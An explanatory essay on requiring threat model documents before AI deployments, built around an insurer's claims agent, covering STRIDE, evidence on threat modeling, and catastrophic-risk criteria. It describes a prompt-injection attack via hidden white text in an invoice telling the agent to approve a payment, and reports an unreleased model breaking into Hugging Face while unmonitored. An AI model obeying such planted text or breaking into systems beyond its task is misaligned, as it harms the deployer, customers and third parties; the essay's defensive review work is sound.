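# Threat model documentation as a security review requirement for AI deployments

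## What a threat model document is and what a security review does with it

A threat model document describes a system, what could go wrong with it, what its builders do about that and what risk remains. Software companies have produced such documents since the late 1990s, and some organisations now require one before they let an AI system go live. The reviewers who judge the document often had no part in building the system.

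An insurer, for example, might want to launch a claims agent. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, and this one reads customers' emails and attachments, queries the policy database and can approve payments up to $500. It runs on a language model from another company, which makes that company the developer and the insurer the deployer. Before launch, a reviewer has to decide whether the insurer knows what could go badly wrong and can accept the risks that its safeguards don't remove. A demonstration in which the agent settles ten honest claims correctly does not help much. Even a long clean record would be weak evidence because, as *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) points out, severe flaws can go unnoticed for years when no attacker has looked for them.

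### The basic terms

*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) defined threat, vulnerability and attack for Microsoft's product teams. A threat is any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on the system. A vulnerability is the flaw that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw. At the insurer, one threat is that the agent pays a claim that isn't owed. The vulnerability might be that the agent treats text in an attachment as an instruction, and the attack might be submitting a repair invoice with a line in white type telling it to approve $480. The document should also cover the agent overpaying because it misread an honest customer's scanned receipt, since a threat need not be malicious.

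Assets are the things worth protecting. The obvious ones are money and policyholders' records. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds users' trust and the integrity of an agent's actions, and warns that teams often under-protect such abstract assets. A threat actor is whoever or whatever could cause harm: a fraudster, a real policyholder with an inflated claim, an employee in the claims department, or the agent itself. Security people sometimes use "threat" for both the actor and the event, as Shostack noted in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), and the double meaning causes some confusion in meetings.

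A trust boundary is a place where data or commands pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. The insurer's inbox sits on one because anyone can write to it and the software that reads it can move money. A mitigation makes a threat less likely or less harmful. The existing $500 ceiling is a mitigation that limits the size of each loss but does not make fraud rarer. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the mitigations and that a named person accepts. For example, the head of claims might agree to bear a certain yearly sum in false small claims.

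### Four questions, a diagram and six categories

Most modern threat modeling follows four questions whose wording Adam Shostack worked out between 2006 and 2014 and explains in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024). A team answers the first, "What are we working on?", by describing the system. Shostack prefers this wording to "What are we building?", which tends to bring in everything that already exists. The insurer's document therefore covers the old policy database only where the agent touches it. The second question, "What can go wrong?", is plain enough for a claims manager to answer. The third is "What are we going to do about it?", and the team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. The fourth, "Did we do a good job?", began as a mechanical check that a diagram and some threats existed, and grew to include whether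 the team fixed the problems it found.

Kohnfelder and Shostack's broadest test of what counts as a threat model is whether it answers the four questions. A security operations guide that answers all four counts, whatever its title.

The third question is about future work, as Shostack intends. Once a team has found its problems and added them to its list of work, the threat modeling may be finished, and the fixes count as ordinary development. This suits a development team, but a reviewer deciding whether the agent may go live on Monday needs to know which mitigations will exist by then. A document submitted for approval should therefore separate the mitigations the team has built from those it only plans.

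The usual way to answer the first question is a data flow diagram, a drawing of where information enters, where it travels and where it rests. Software designers had this tool long before security people borrowed it: Stevens, Myers and Constantine presented it in modern form in May 1974, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Larry L. Constantine*. It has four elements:

- external entities, which lie outside the builders' control (the customer, the bank)
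- processes, meaning running code (the agent)
- data stores (the policy database, the log)
- data flows, drawn as arrows between the others (an email, a query, a payment order)

Microsoft added a dotted line to mark the trust boundary. A reader can then follow the arrows from a stranger's attachment to a payment order and see each boundary they cross. According to Shostack, a typical diagram has between 10 and 150 elements, and the claims agent's would be near the bottom of that range. For AI systems, Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* lists further things for teams to map, including how the system assembles the model's input, which tools the model can call and where a human has to approve.

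STRIDE is a memory aid for the second question, and its six letters stand for categories of threat. Kohnfelder and Garg introduced it in an internal Microsoft journal on 1 April 1999, and outsiders could not read the paper for over a decade (Shostack + Associates, *20 Years of STRIDE*).

| Category | What happens | An instance at the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes as another user or system | A fraudster writes from a policyholder's hijacked mailbox |
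| Tampering | Someone changes data without authority | Someone edits a repair invoice on its way to the insurer |
| Repudiation | Someone does wrong and can deny it, for want of a record | The log does not show which email led to a payment |
| Information disclosure | Someone sees data they have no right to see | An employee reads medical details in the agent's log |
| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unavailable | A flood of huge attachments stalls every claim |
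| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains powers beyond their own | A customer's email text makes the agent approve that customer's claim |

Kohnfelder and Garg did not expect teams to address every threat. They thought it reasonable in many cases to leave denial of service unaddressed, as long as the team identified the case and gave its reasons. Modern documents do much the same when they record a residual risk. Early sessions relied on brainstorming, and it was doubtful that even experts found every threat this way. Microsoft therefore later had teams apply STRIDE to the diagram one element at a time, looking for the threats that each kind of element tends to attract.

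The list reflects the flaws for which Microsoft issued updates. Shostack did not claim that it applies everywhere, and he expected other organisations to extend or replace it. The claims agent is a reason to extend it, because an overpayment after an unintentional misreading is hard to fit into the six categories.

### What an AI system adds

Conventional software can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stretch of text, and predicts the next fragment from all of it. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions, like the white type in the repair invoice.

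The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop that attack by fixing in advance which part of a query is the command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that the comparison is misleading because language models do not separate commands from other text and may never do so. Filtering out suspicious phrases does not solve the problem, because an attacker can keep rewording the command. His argument looks sound for current models. If he is right, a threat model document that lists prompt injection as solved is wrong and must list it as a residual risk instead.

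Two other attacks come up often. Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. Model theft means copying a model without permission, either by taking its files or by querying it enough to train an imitation on its answers. Both fall mostly on the developer in this example, unless the insurer trains the model further on its own claims. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, 2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy, gives a fuller list of attacks and pairs each class with mitigations. According to the OECD's summary, it also assesses where those mitigations fall short.

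Behaviour also varies between runs. The same email may lead to a payment today and a polite query tomorrow, so one clean test is weak evidence that the agent is safe. Microsoft points out that a failure that occurs once in a million interactions can occur thousands of times a day in a global product, so multiplying a severe impact by a tiny probability understates the risk. It advises prioritising threats by impact and using likelihood to shape the response. Even at the insurer's smaller scale, if the agent handles 2,000 emails a day and goes wrong on one in 10,000, it goes wrong about every five days.

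David C writes that when a model can call tools, prompt injection can do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to those tools. Anyone who can steer the claims agent through an email can in effect approve payments of up to $500, and can do so again with the next email. He passes on a rule from an online discussion that while a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, the rule forbids the insurer's design for the claims agent, because no insurer lets strangers approve their own claims. A team that wants to keep the feature needs a safeguard outside the model, such as ordinary code that checks each payment against the policy, and then has to state what risk remains.

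### Documents that look similar

A risk register is a list of an organisation's risks, usually with an owner and a rating for each, though it can contain very little detail. HITRUST, which certifies companies' security controls, requires a register of AI threats to include at least a description of each threat and the part of the system it concerns. A team could meet that minimum without mentioning any safeguards. The same HITRUST framework separately requires threat modeling, in which an organisation works out which countermeasures it has and which it still needs.

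In a penetration test, hired testers attack the running system and report how they got in. Their findings are facts, unlike a threat model's entries, but cover only the routes the testers tried. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling* contrasts the "random" issues that such tests find with an analysis that starts from the architecture. The insurer would want both, using the threat model to choose targets and the test to check whether the payment check withstands attack.

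Developers publish model cards, which summarise a trained model's intended uses, test results and known limits. The card is the same whether a deployer builds a poetry game or a claims agent, so it cannot cover the insurer's inbox or its payment limit. Kohnfelder and Shostack make the general point that the same component receives very different inputs in different systems.

The safety case is the closest document to a threat model in ambition. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its author aims to establish that conclusion, whereas a good threat model may lead its readers to decide that the system should not launch.

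### Why the requirement has two parts

In the examples so far, the victims have been the insurer and its customers, and most of the harm has come from attacks or abuse. These are security risks. Catastrophic risk is the risk that an AI system materially contributes to mass casualties or comparably large damage, with thresholds that vary across laws and company policies. It can arise even when a system works as built. For example, a paying user might ask a general-purpose assistant for help making a pathogen more dangerous, and get it. Nobody has spoofed an identity or exceeded a permission, and the data flow diagram shows an ordinary question and answer, so a team could apply STRIDE faithfully and miss the problem entirely. The system may also be the threat actor, as when an agent breaks into outside computers because that helps it finish a task. The two kinds of risk can overlap, since a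 thief who steals a capable model may then use it to cause mass harm.

A security review asks for criteria as well as threat models because a team left alone chooses which threats to analyse, and no analysis can cover every threat. Kohnfelder and Shostack think it is a merit of a threat model document that it can show these limits, for example that the designers did not try to defend against a malicious administrator. But when the document doesn't mention a risk, a reviewer cannot tell whether the team ruled it out or never thought of it.

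A risk criterion is a stated rule for deciding whether a kind of risk must be assessed for a given system. One criterion might require any system that can move money to be assessed for fraud through its inputs. Another might require an assessment of weapons misuse wherever users can get expert-level biology out of the model. The claims agent clearly meets the first. Whether it meets the second depends on the underlying model and on how much of its capability a customer can reach by email. The team may well conclude that the second doesn't apply, in which case it writes down why. Criteria without threat models would be no better, because everyone at the insurer could agree that fraud matters while nobody had traced how an attachment reaches the payment system.

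### The review gate

A review gate is a point in development that a system may not pass until named reviewers approve it. Review gates predate the AI systems they now apply to. Shostack reports that by 2008 Microsoft required individuals to sign off that a threat model's trust boundaries were complete and that it accurately described what the team was building. Medical device makers already submit threat models to US regulators as part of approval.

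Organisations arrange the gate differently, but in one workable arrangement for the insurer, the product team submits the document because it knows the system. A security reviewer from outside the team decides whether the analysis is adequate, including whether the diagram leaves out a trust boundary, which the head of claims is badly placed to judge. The head of claims separately decides whether to accept the residual risk, because that role answers for the losses and a security engineer has no particular standing to say how much fraud the company can afford.

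The reviewers can approve the launch, or approve it on conditions, for instance that a clerk confirms every payment until the team has test results for the payment check. They can send the document back if the analysis is inadequate, without deciding whether the system should launch. They can also refuse the launch. Refusal has to be a real possibility because engineering cannot remove all of the risk, and David C writes that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. The insurer might lose fairly little from a refusal, since the agent could still read the emails and draft a decision, and a clerk would approve the payment.

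## Whether writing threat models down improves security

Arguments for requiring a threat model document usually combine three claims: that analysing threats finds flaws, that writing the analysis down helps further, and that requiring the document before launch helps further still. There is less evidence for each successive claim. People who analyse a system do find real problems, though they miss many. Writing the analysis down plausibly helps in several ways, but researchers have hardly measured how much. Nobody seems to have compared requiring the document before launch with not requiring it.

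An organisation could accept one of these claims and reject the others. If the benefit came entirely from the analysis, the insurer's team could spend an afternoon at a whiteboard working out the threats to the claims agent, fix the problems it found and skip the document.

### What analysis finds and what it misses

Going through a diagram one element at a time, as Microsoft had its teams do, makes people examine parts of a system they would otherwise overlook. A team reviewing the claims agent this way reaches the log and has to ask who can read it, a question that might never come up in a discussion of fraud.

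*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured how well this works for STRIDE. Over three years, 57 master's students in computer science analysed a digital publishing system for newspapers. In the first two years, 41 of them, in ten teams, worked on a version with no security controls. Each team applied STRIDE to its own diagram of the system, using published checklists, and wrote up each threat. Two security experts then marked the reports.

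On average the teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 if the time spent writing them up is included. About four in five of the threats they reported were correct (a precision of 0.81), but they found only about a third of the threats that applied to the system (a recall of 0.36). One team raised that average by finding 53 of 55, while the other nine had an average recall of about 0.29. The number of correct threats a team found did not correlate with the hours it spent. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with login and access controls, and their results were slightly worse, at 0.5 correct threats per hour, a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31.

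The recall figure is an imperfect measure of how many serious threats were missed. The experts counted a threat as missed if it applied to the system and was in the checklists but not in the report. Some of the missed threats may have been trivial, and a serious threat outside the checklists would not have counted. Checklists of that age do not cover prompt injection, for instance.

Still, the low recall should worry a reviewer more than the occasional wrong entry. If the insurer's team lists 12 valid threats and finds about the same share as the students did, it has missed about 20 more. Professionals who know their own system may well do better. The students also seem not to have realised how much they had missed, so a team's confidence in its list is weak evidence that the list is complete.

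Scandariato and colleagues had no comparison group working without STRIDE, so they cannot show that the method works better than ordinary careful thinking. The closest they came to a comparison was a side observation in the third year, when the teams wrote security requirements both before and after the analysis. Beforehand, every team neglected authentication, although the assignment asked for it, because they assumed the system would know who its customers were. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins. This is encouraging, but it comes from four teams, and people are likely to do better on a second attempt at a problem.

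*The Battle for New York* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial of threat modeling at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers and had not used threat modeling before. In 2017, 25 volunteers, over a third of its staff, took a one-hour class and then applied the Center of Gravity method to their own jobs. The method starts from the one asset that everything else depends on. The analyst works out what that asset needs to function, what would break it and who could cause that, and then writes a defence plan. Applying the method took 37 minutes on average.

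The 25 plans contained 147 mitigations. The participants considered about a third of these new and nearly another third improvements on existing defences. The city adopted many of them, and Stevens and colleagues looked at the logs after 120 days:

- The city had put 1,331 monitoring sensors on machines that it had not monitored before, and its staff had responded to 541 intrusion attempts there.
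- It had added a second login step for 80 accounts, which stopped attackers from taking over five privileged ones.
- It had invited outside researchers to attack a web service for 24 hours, and they had found three unknown vulnerabilities.

This is probably the best field evidence that threat modeling improves security, but it has obvious gaps. The study had no comparison group, and its participants were volunteers. Nobody could count intrusion attempts on those machines before the new sensors were installed, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 541. Detecting an attempt is also different from avoiding a loss, although the engineer in charge of the sensors thought that all 541 could have succeeded or caused an outage. Most of the measures were standard advice that a consultant with a checklist might also have given. But the city was already following the applicable standards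 and had not adopted these measures, so something about the exercise got it to act.

Other experiments mostly compare one method with another. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), for example, measured the productivity and precision of two ways of applying STRIDE. Such results help a team choose a method but cannot show what happens to a team that uses none. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), which is mainly about how people validate threats, notes that practitioners in studies of agile development agreed that threat analysis leads to a more secure product. Their opinion is some evidence of a benefit, though people often think well of work they have spent hours on.

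### What writing adds

Writing threat models down takes a lot of time. In the first two years of the student study, teams spent about as long documenting threats as finding them. Their template was fairly elaborate, and a shorter one would presumably take less time, but the written record still has to be useful enough to justify a large share of the effort.

Writing a threat model down lets other people challenge its assumptions. Suppose the insurer's team assumes that the mail system removes hidden text from attachments before the agent reads them. This may never come up in conversation. If the team writes it down, the person who runs the mail system can point out that the system only scans for viruses.

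Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, examined the assumptions people write down when asked for them. They collected 640 from 96 threat models of the same system, a service that generates and delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Students made 91 of the models and experts made five. People mostly used assumptions to rule threats out, as 58% of the students' assumptions and 74% of the experts' did. A typical assumption, "Encryption keys are stored safely", rules out every threat that begins with a stolen key. If it is false, the system faces all of those threats, but the list of threats won't show them.

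The assumptions were also hard to use. About 70% of the students' assumptions and 58% of the experts' stated a condition without explaining how it affected the threats, so a reader who later learns that the passwords are not encrypted cannot tell which threats to reconsider. Fewer than one in ten assumptions mentioned the attacker, even indirectly. The insurer could avoid much of these problems by adding a few words to each assumption, such as "if this is false, hidden instructions in attachments can reach the agent".

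These findings support part of the mechanism, because people rest much of their analysis on assumptions and writing makes them visible. But Van Landuyt and Joosen did not test whether anyone challenges those assumptions, or whether a challenge leads to a fix. All the threat models also covered a single system, and most of the participants were students.

A written threat model can also show testers what to test. If the claims agent's document describes how white text in a repair invoice could trigger a $480 payment, a tester can submit 50 such invoices and see whether the payment check stops them. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 security staff at seven large organisations and heard that a threat model makes penetration testing simpler. Testing in turn tends to bring back problems that a team has left unresolved.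 These claims are plausible but rest on interviews. The study did not compare how many flaws testers found with and without a threat model.

The evidence that written knowledge survives staff changes is even weaker. Four participants in New York realised during the exercise that their work depended too much on personal relationships and too little on written policy, and one worried that high turnover could end some projects. Two others thought threat modeling would help new colleagues settle in. These opinions are sensible, and a new engineer would probably learn something from a decent record of why the payment limit is $500. But documents can go out of date, and an engineer who inherits a wrong one may be worse off than one who has to ask. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) cites a 2020 survey of 146 practitioners which found that software documentation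 commonly contains errors and leaves out information, mainly because people lack the time to write it.

How much a written threat model helps depends on what people write in it. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) reports on two teams in one industrial case. One team used ordinary STRIDE and documented 27 threats. The other used eSTRIDE, a variant that steers the analysis towards fewer threats, and documented 13. The assessors found that 15 of the STRIDE team's entries contained too little information to judge. The team had noted, for example, that someone could hack the phone, without discussing how. That left the STRIDE team with 12 correct threats and the eSTRIDE team with 13, found at similar rates of 3 and 2.6 per hour. Two teams are far too few to judge the methods, but the case does show that the number of entries is a poor measure of a threat model's quality.

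The New York plans had a similar weakness. Two senior leaders judged 24 of the 25 plans likely to address the threats, but found nine too thin to carry out. One security analyst proposed "Better change control. Better roll back procedures" without saying what would change. Scandariato and colleagues noticed that vagueness could also hide mistakes, as many of the wrong threats in their students' reports came without a realistic course of action. This suggests that writing out an attack step by step may also help an author discover that it does not work.

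Researchers have paid little attention to the finished document. Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka interviewed 15 people, mainly software engineers and security experts, about whether threat reports from two popular tools help readers act. They say that earlier work looked at the tools' functions and features, and that their study is the first to focus on the reports.

### What a required document adds

If analyzing threats and writing them down helps, a team could do both voluntarily. A review requirement could add something by ensuring that the document gets written at all, by putting it in front of a reader who did not help build the system, and by making a named person accept whatever risk remains.

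Many teams do not write a threat model unless required to. Cruzes, Jaatun and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges and Experiences with Applying Microsoft Threat Modeling in Agile Development Projects*, found that threat modeling was not widely adopted in agile projects, where teams build software in short cycles. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes a case study that listed 21 challenges to adopting it. Bernsmed, Cruzes and colleagues (2021), in *Adopting threat modelling in agile software development projects*, combined four studies of how agile teams model threats. Among other things, they observed five teams in one organisation and analysed their documents, interviewed eight people from four organisations and surveyed 45 students at two universities. Methods like these can show how teams work and what gets in their way, but not whether teams that model threats release safer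 software or whether requiring other teams to do it would help.

Someone still has to act on a threat model's findings once they are written down. Suppose the insurer's team has found that nothing outside the language model checks payments. The team plans to build a check, but the work competes with features that the claims department wants, and it could easily slip for months. With a gate, the agent can't go live without the check unless the head of claims accepts that in writing, and the head of claims might decide to wait instead.

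The gate would address a weakness at the Dutch organisations, where following up on a threat model was mostly ad hoc and usually the team's own job, though security staff chased some severe problems. One participant said that follow-up varied with the team and with the priorities of the product owner, who decides what the team builds next. Managers rarely attended the sessions, and participants found it hard to get them to follow up. This doesn't prove that requiring a signature changes decisions. Some managers will sign whatever they have to, and I know of no measurement of how many.

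There is some evidence that an outside reader can tell a useful document from an empty one. The two leaders in New York identified the nine thin plans and rejected a fictitious entry that the researchers had planted among the real ones. The assessors in the industrial case identified the 15 entries that lacked information. But in both cases, the people whose work was being judged had little reason to mislead the readers. A team close to launch has more reason to make a thin analysis look thorough. The New York leaders also knew the environment far better than many reviewers would.

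No published study appears to compare security outcomes with and without a mandatory threat model document, although a company may have done so internally and relevant work may exist under another name. Microsoft was well placed to provide figures, but according to Scandariato and colleagues, it had published none on STRIDE's effectiveness as of 2015.

Recent work does not show whether writing threat models down improves security. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares methods by the threats they cover. Appel's review argues for adding security sections to machine learning documentation but does not measure what happens to the systems afterwards.

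Comparing systems that were required to have a documented threat model with systems that weren't would be hard. Organisations tend to require threat models for their riskiest systems, so those systems could have more incidents even if the requirement helped. Testers with a good threat model may also find more flaws, which would make the documented systems look worse. A convincing study would have to randomly assign the requirement among similar systems and count serious incidents for long enough to see a difference. Because serious incidents are rare, it would need many systems, and few companies would agree to exempt half of theirs.

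### The objection that a mandate produces paper

Many security people doubt that requiring threat modeling would help, even if the practice itself does. Most of the security people Verreydt and colleagues interviewed wanted development teams to see its value for themselves. They feared that a requirement would turn it into a checkbox exercise, and their organisations rarely imposed one.

A documentation requirement may lead teams to write the least that passes or, worse, to stop recording what they know. One participant predicted that under compliance requirements "they will just not write stuff down anymore". If the insurer's product manager writes "a customer may be able to steer the agent into approving a payment", the reviewer will have questions and the launch may slip. "Prompt injection: mitigated by input filtering" could be approved quickly. The requirement would then have made the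 document less truthful than a private note between colleagues, and the head of claims would rely on it when accepting the remaining risk.

New York offers some support for the objection. The city's defenders had standards to comply with and assessments to pass, but basic protections were still missing. One defender remarked that compliance was only as good as the last assessment. A short exercise that people volunteered for and applied to their own jobs prompted the organisation to act. A week later, six participants turned a wall of the main meeting room into a board of urgent priorities, which the leadership later adopted as a formal way of tracking the work. If the exercise had been mandatory, with a form to return by a deadline, it might have produced only completed forms.

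But this is a worry about mandates in general more than a finding about threat model documents. The Dutch interviewees all worked in security and were predicting how developers would behave. Their organisations seldom required threat modeling, so many interviewees may have had little chance to see how developers responded to a requirement. Some of the organisations did require it for critical applications, apparently judging the risk of empty paperwork worth taking where a failure would do the most damage.

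Voluntary documentation can also be incomplete. Appel describes a 2022 study by Liang and colleagues of machine learning models in a setting that encouraged model cards. Fewer than half of the models had a card, and fewer than 20% of those cards had anything in the section on risks, limitations and biases. Authors filled in the sections on training and citation most often. These cards are not threat models, and their authors were often not launching a product, but they suggest that people who can choose what to document tend to leave out the part a security reviewer most needs.

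I think the objection is therefore a good argument against a gate that only checks whether a document exists, but a much weaker one against a gate where a competent reader can ask for evidence and send the document back. Such a gate can still fail if teams are penalised for honesty, which is a reason to use conditional approvals. A team that admits it has no payment check could launch on time with a clerk confirming every payment, while a team that claims to have one would have to show the test results. Admitting the gap would then be easier than pretending to have the check, at least when the reviewer asks for the results.

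An organisation can also collect some of the missing evidence itself. For each launch, the insurer could record which flaws the team found before writing the threat model, which it found while writing it and which the reviewer found. It could also record any later incidents and whether the threat model had covered them. This would not be a controlled study, and reviewers who know their findings are being counted may raise trivial points to look useful. But if ten launches pass without a review changing a design, delaying a release or adding a condition, the insurer has good reason to suspect that the requirement is producing documents without improving security.

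## Setting the criteria for which risks must be assessed

An organisation writes its risk criteria once, before any team starts its analysis. Each team then applies them to its own system and records the result.

### What a usable criterion contains

Suppose the insurer's policy tells teams to assess AI systems "with significant security risks". The claims team could argue in good faith that a $500 limit makes the risk insignificant, and a reviewer who disagreed would have no criterion to cite. The wording is also circular, since the team would have to assess the risk to find out whether an assessment is required.

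A testable criterion might read: "A team must assess payment fraud if its AI system reads text from outside the company and could pay out more than $10,000 in a day. The team works this out from the system's permissions and expected volume. Only the security reviewer may waive the assessment, and only on proof that a person approves every payment." It has five parts:

- the kind of harm (payment fraud)
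- a severity threshold ($10,000 in a day)
- the systems it covers (those that read outside text and can pay)
- the evidence that triggers it (permissions and volume)
- who may rule the risk out, and on what grounds (the security reviewer, on proof that a person approves every payment)

The claims agent easily meets this criterion. Its $500 ceiling applies only to individual payments, so 21 payments of that size would exceed the threshold. At 2,000 emails a day, its permissions would allow $1 million in payments daily.

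The $10,000 figure is somewhat arbitrary, as any such number will be. But the insurer can argue about it once, when no launch date is at stake, instead of arguing about what "significant" means before every launch.

The best triggers are facts that someone can look up early, such as which data the system can read and who can send it text. A team's own estimate of likelihood is a poor trigger because it comes from the analysis that the criterion is supposed to trigger. Safeguards shouldn't count at this stage either. If the claims team could skip the fraud assessment because it has a payment check, nobody would examine that check. Similarly, under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on its models' most dangerous capabilities, OpenAI tests for those capabilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and only then considers which safeguards it needs.

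A criterion also needs a default for when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new AI laws, reports that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Assuming that a model is below the threshold can be dangerous. During testing in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist's account in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Cyberattacks were already on OpenAI's list of risks, so a longer list would not have helped.

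The person who wants to launch a system should not rule out a risk alone. When it is unclear whether the *Preparedness Framework* covers a model, OpenAI leaves the decision to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders. At the insurer, the product team could propose an exclusion and the security reviewer could accept or reject it. The reason for an exclusion should be something anyone can check, such as "the agent's database account cannot write," rather than an assumption such as "customers are unlikely to try this."

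### Catastrophic risk in law and in company policy

A deployer will usually do better to borrow a threshold for catastrophic risk than to invent one. *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property losses. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarizes these as autonomous crime, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

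An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to another California Assembly analysis. Restatements of the definition also tend to change it slightly. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives the threshold as "50 or more" people. OpenAI's governance framework mentions more than 50 fatalities and leaves out serious injuries, so an incident that killed ten people and badly injured sixty would exceed the legal threshold but not the framework's figure. An organisation that borrows the definition should copy the statute's words. Even then, somebody must judge what is "foreseeable" and "material", because the numbers only set how large the harm must be.

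The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code that providers of general-purpose AI models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. It relies more on a process than on a numerical threshold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that before releasing a model with potential systemic risks in the EU, or significantly updating it, providers must identify those risks, judge their likelihood and severity, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, providers must mitigate them and repeat the process. Signatories must search for risks in a structured way and always consider four: cyberattacks, the weapons on California's list, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, such as election interference. They may use less than state-of-the-art methods only if they can show that those methods conclusively rule out systemic risk.

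OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains something a law rarely offers, namely tests for deciding what belongs on the list. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if the risk it creates passes all five:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** evaluations exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
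- **Severe:** a plausible threat model ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors using the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

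Three areas passed the tests: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research itself. OpenAI put five others in a second group, Research Categories, because they could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the tests. This group includes nuclear and radiological weapons, despite their severity, because OpenAI argues that it cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. The tests therefore partly sort risks by how well a company can study them, which is reasonable for planning research but a poor reason for a reviewer to disregard a risk.

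The definitions classify some cases differently. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under California's definition but would fall below OpenAI's severity threshold. A thousand separate frauds adding up to $1 billion would not meet the Californian definition, because no single incident is large enough. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025 after deciding that it did not fit the criteria. Its governance framework applies different criteria and covers much the same risk under the name harmful manipulation, though OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory.

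California's threshold seems the best starting point for a deployer that needs a single one, because it includes numbers and covers far more risks than OpenAI's. The insurer might drop the single-incident condition, since a billion-dollar loss is no better for it when it happens slowly.

It is worth checking that OpenAI's tests still apply before citing them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about the company's Astra model as signs of growing risk. Constantin reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the *Preparedness Framework* the same day. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* still applied the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold to that model. OpenAI lists no replacement among the safety posts it published between 7 October and 9 November 2026, so the April 2025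 version appears to be the latest full text.

### What SaferAI found in twelve company frameworks

OpenAI's two documents are among the policies on catastrophic risk that AI companies have published. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a score, quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion.

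Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Risk identification, the area closest to setting criteria, had the lowest median of the four areas at 16%. Most companies scored near zero on finding risks they did not already know about. They worked from set categories such as weapons and cyberattacks and had no defined process for noticing anything else.

Every company also scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often defined thresholds with words like "severe" or "acceptable" and gave no measurable condition. These companies have far more safety staff than the insurer, but their wording has the same problem as its "significant". Companies also often wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision.

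These scores have limitations. SaferAI scored the companies against its own benchmark of good practice, which one of its scorers had helped to write, and scoring involves judgement. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether commitments were written down, so a company with careful staff but a thin document would score badly. Some frameworks have changed since, and the scores predate OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework.

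A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 47% on risk identification, nearly three times the median, so an impossibly high standard does not fully explain the low median. Much of what the frameworks lacked was already in another company's framework. A deployer writing its first criteria can borrow from these frameworks too.

### Criteria for security risks

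SB 53 and the EU Code help little with ordinary security risks. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), from the law firm Goodwin, notes that SB 53 focuses on catastrophe rather than more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy. A deployer needs its own criteria for the harms it is most likely to see, and four properties of the system are enough to start with. The wording and numbers below are suggestions for each organisation to adjust.

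| Property | The team must assess the risk if | What it then assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Data sensitivity | The system can read health, bank or identity data about more than 100 people | How someone without a right to the data could get it |
| Exposure to untrusted input | Anyone outside the company can put text, images or files in front of the model, even indirectly | Prompt injection and forged documents |
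| Power to act | The system can move money, change records, run code or send messages outside without a person approving each action | Hijacked actions and honest mistakes |
| Reversibility | The company could not fully undo a wrong action within one working day | How far the harm spreads before anyone notices |

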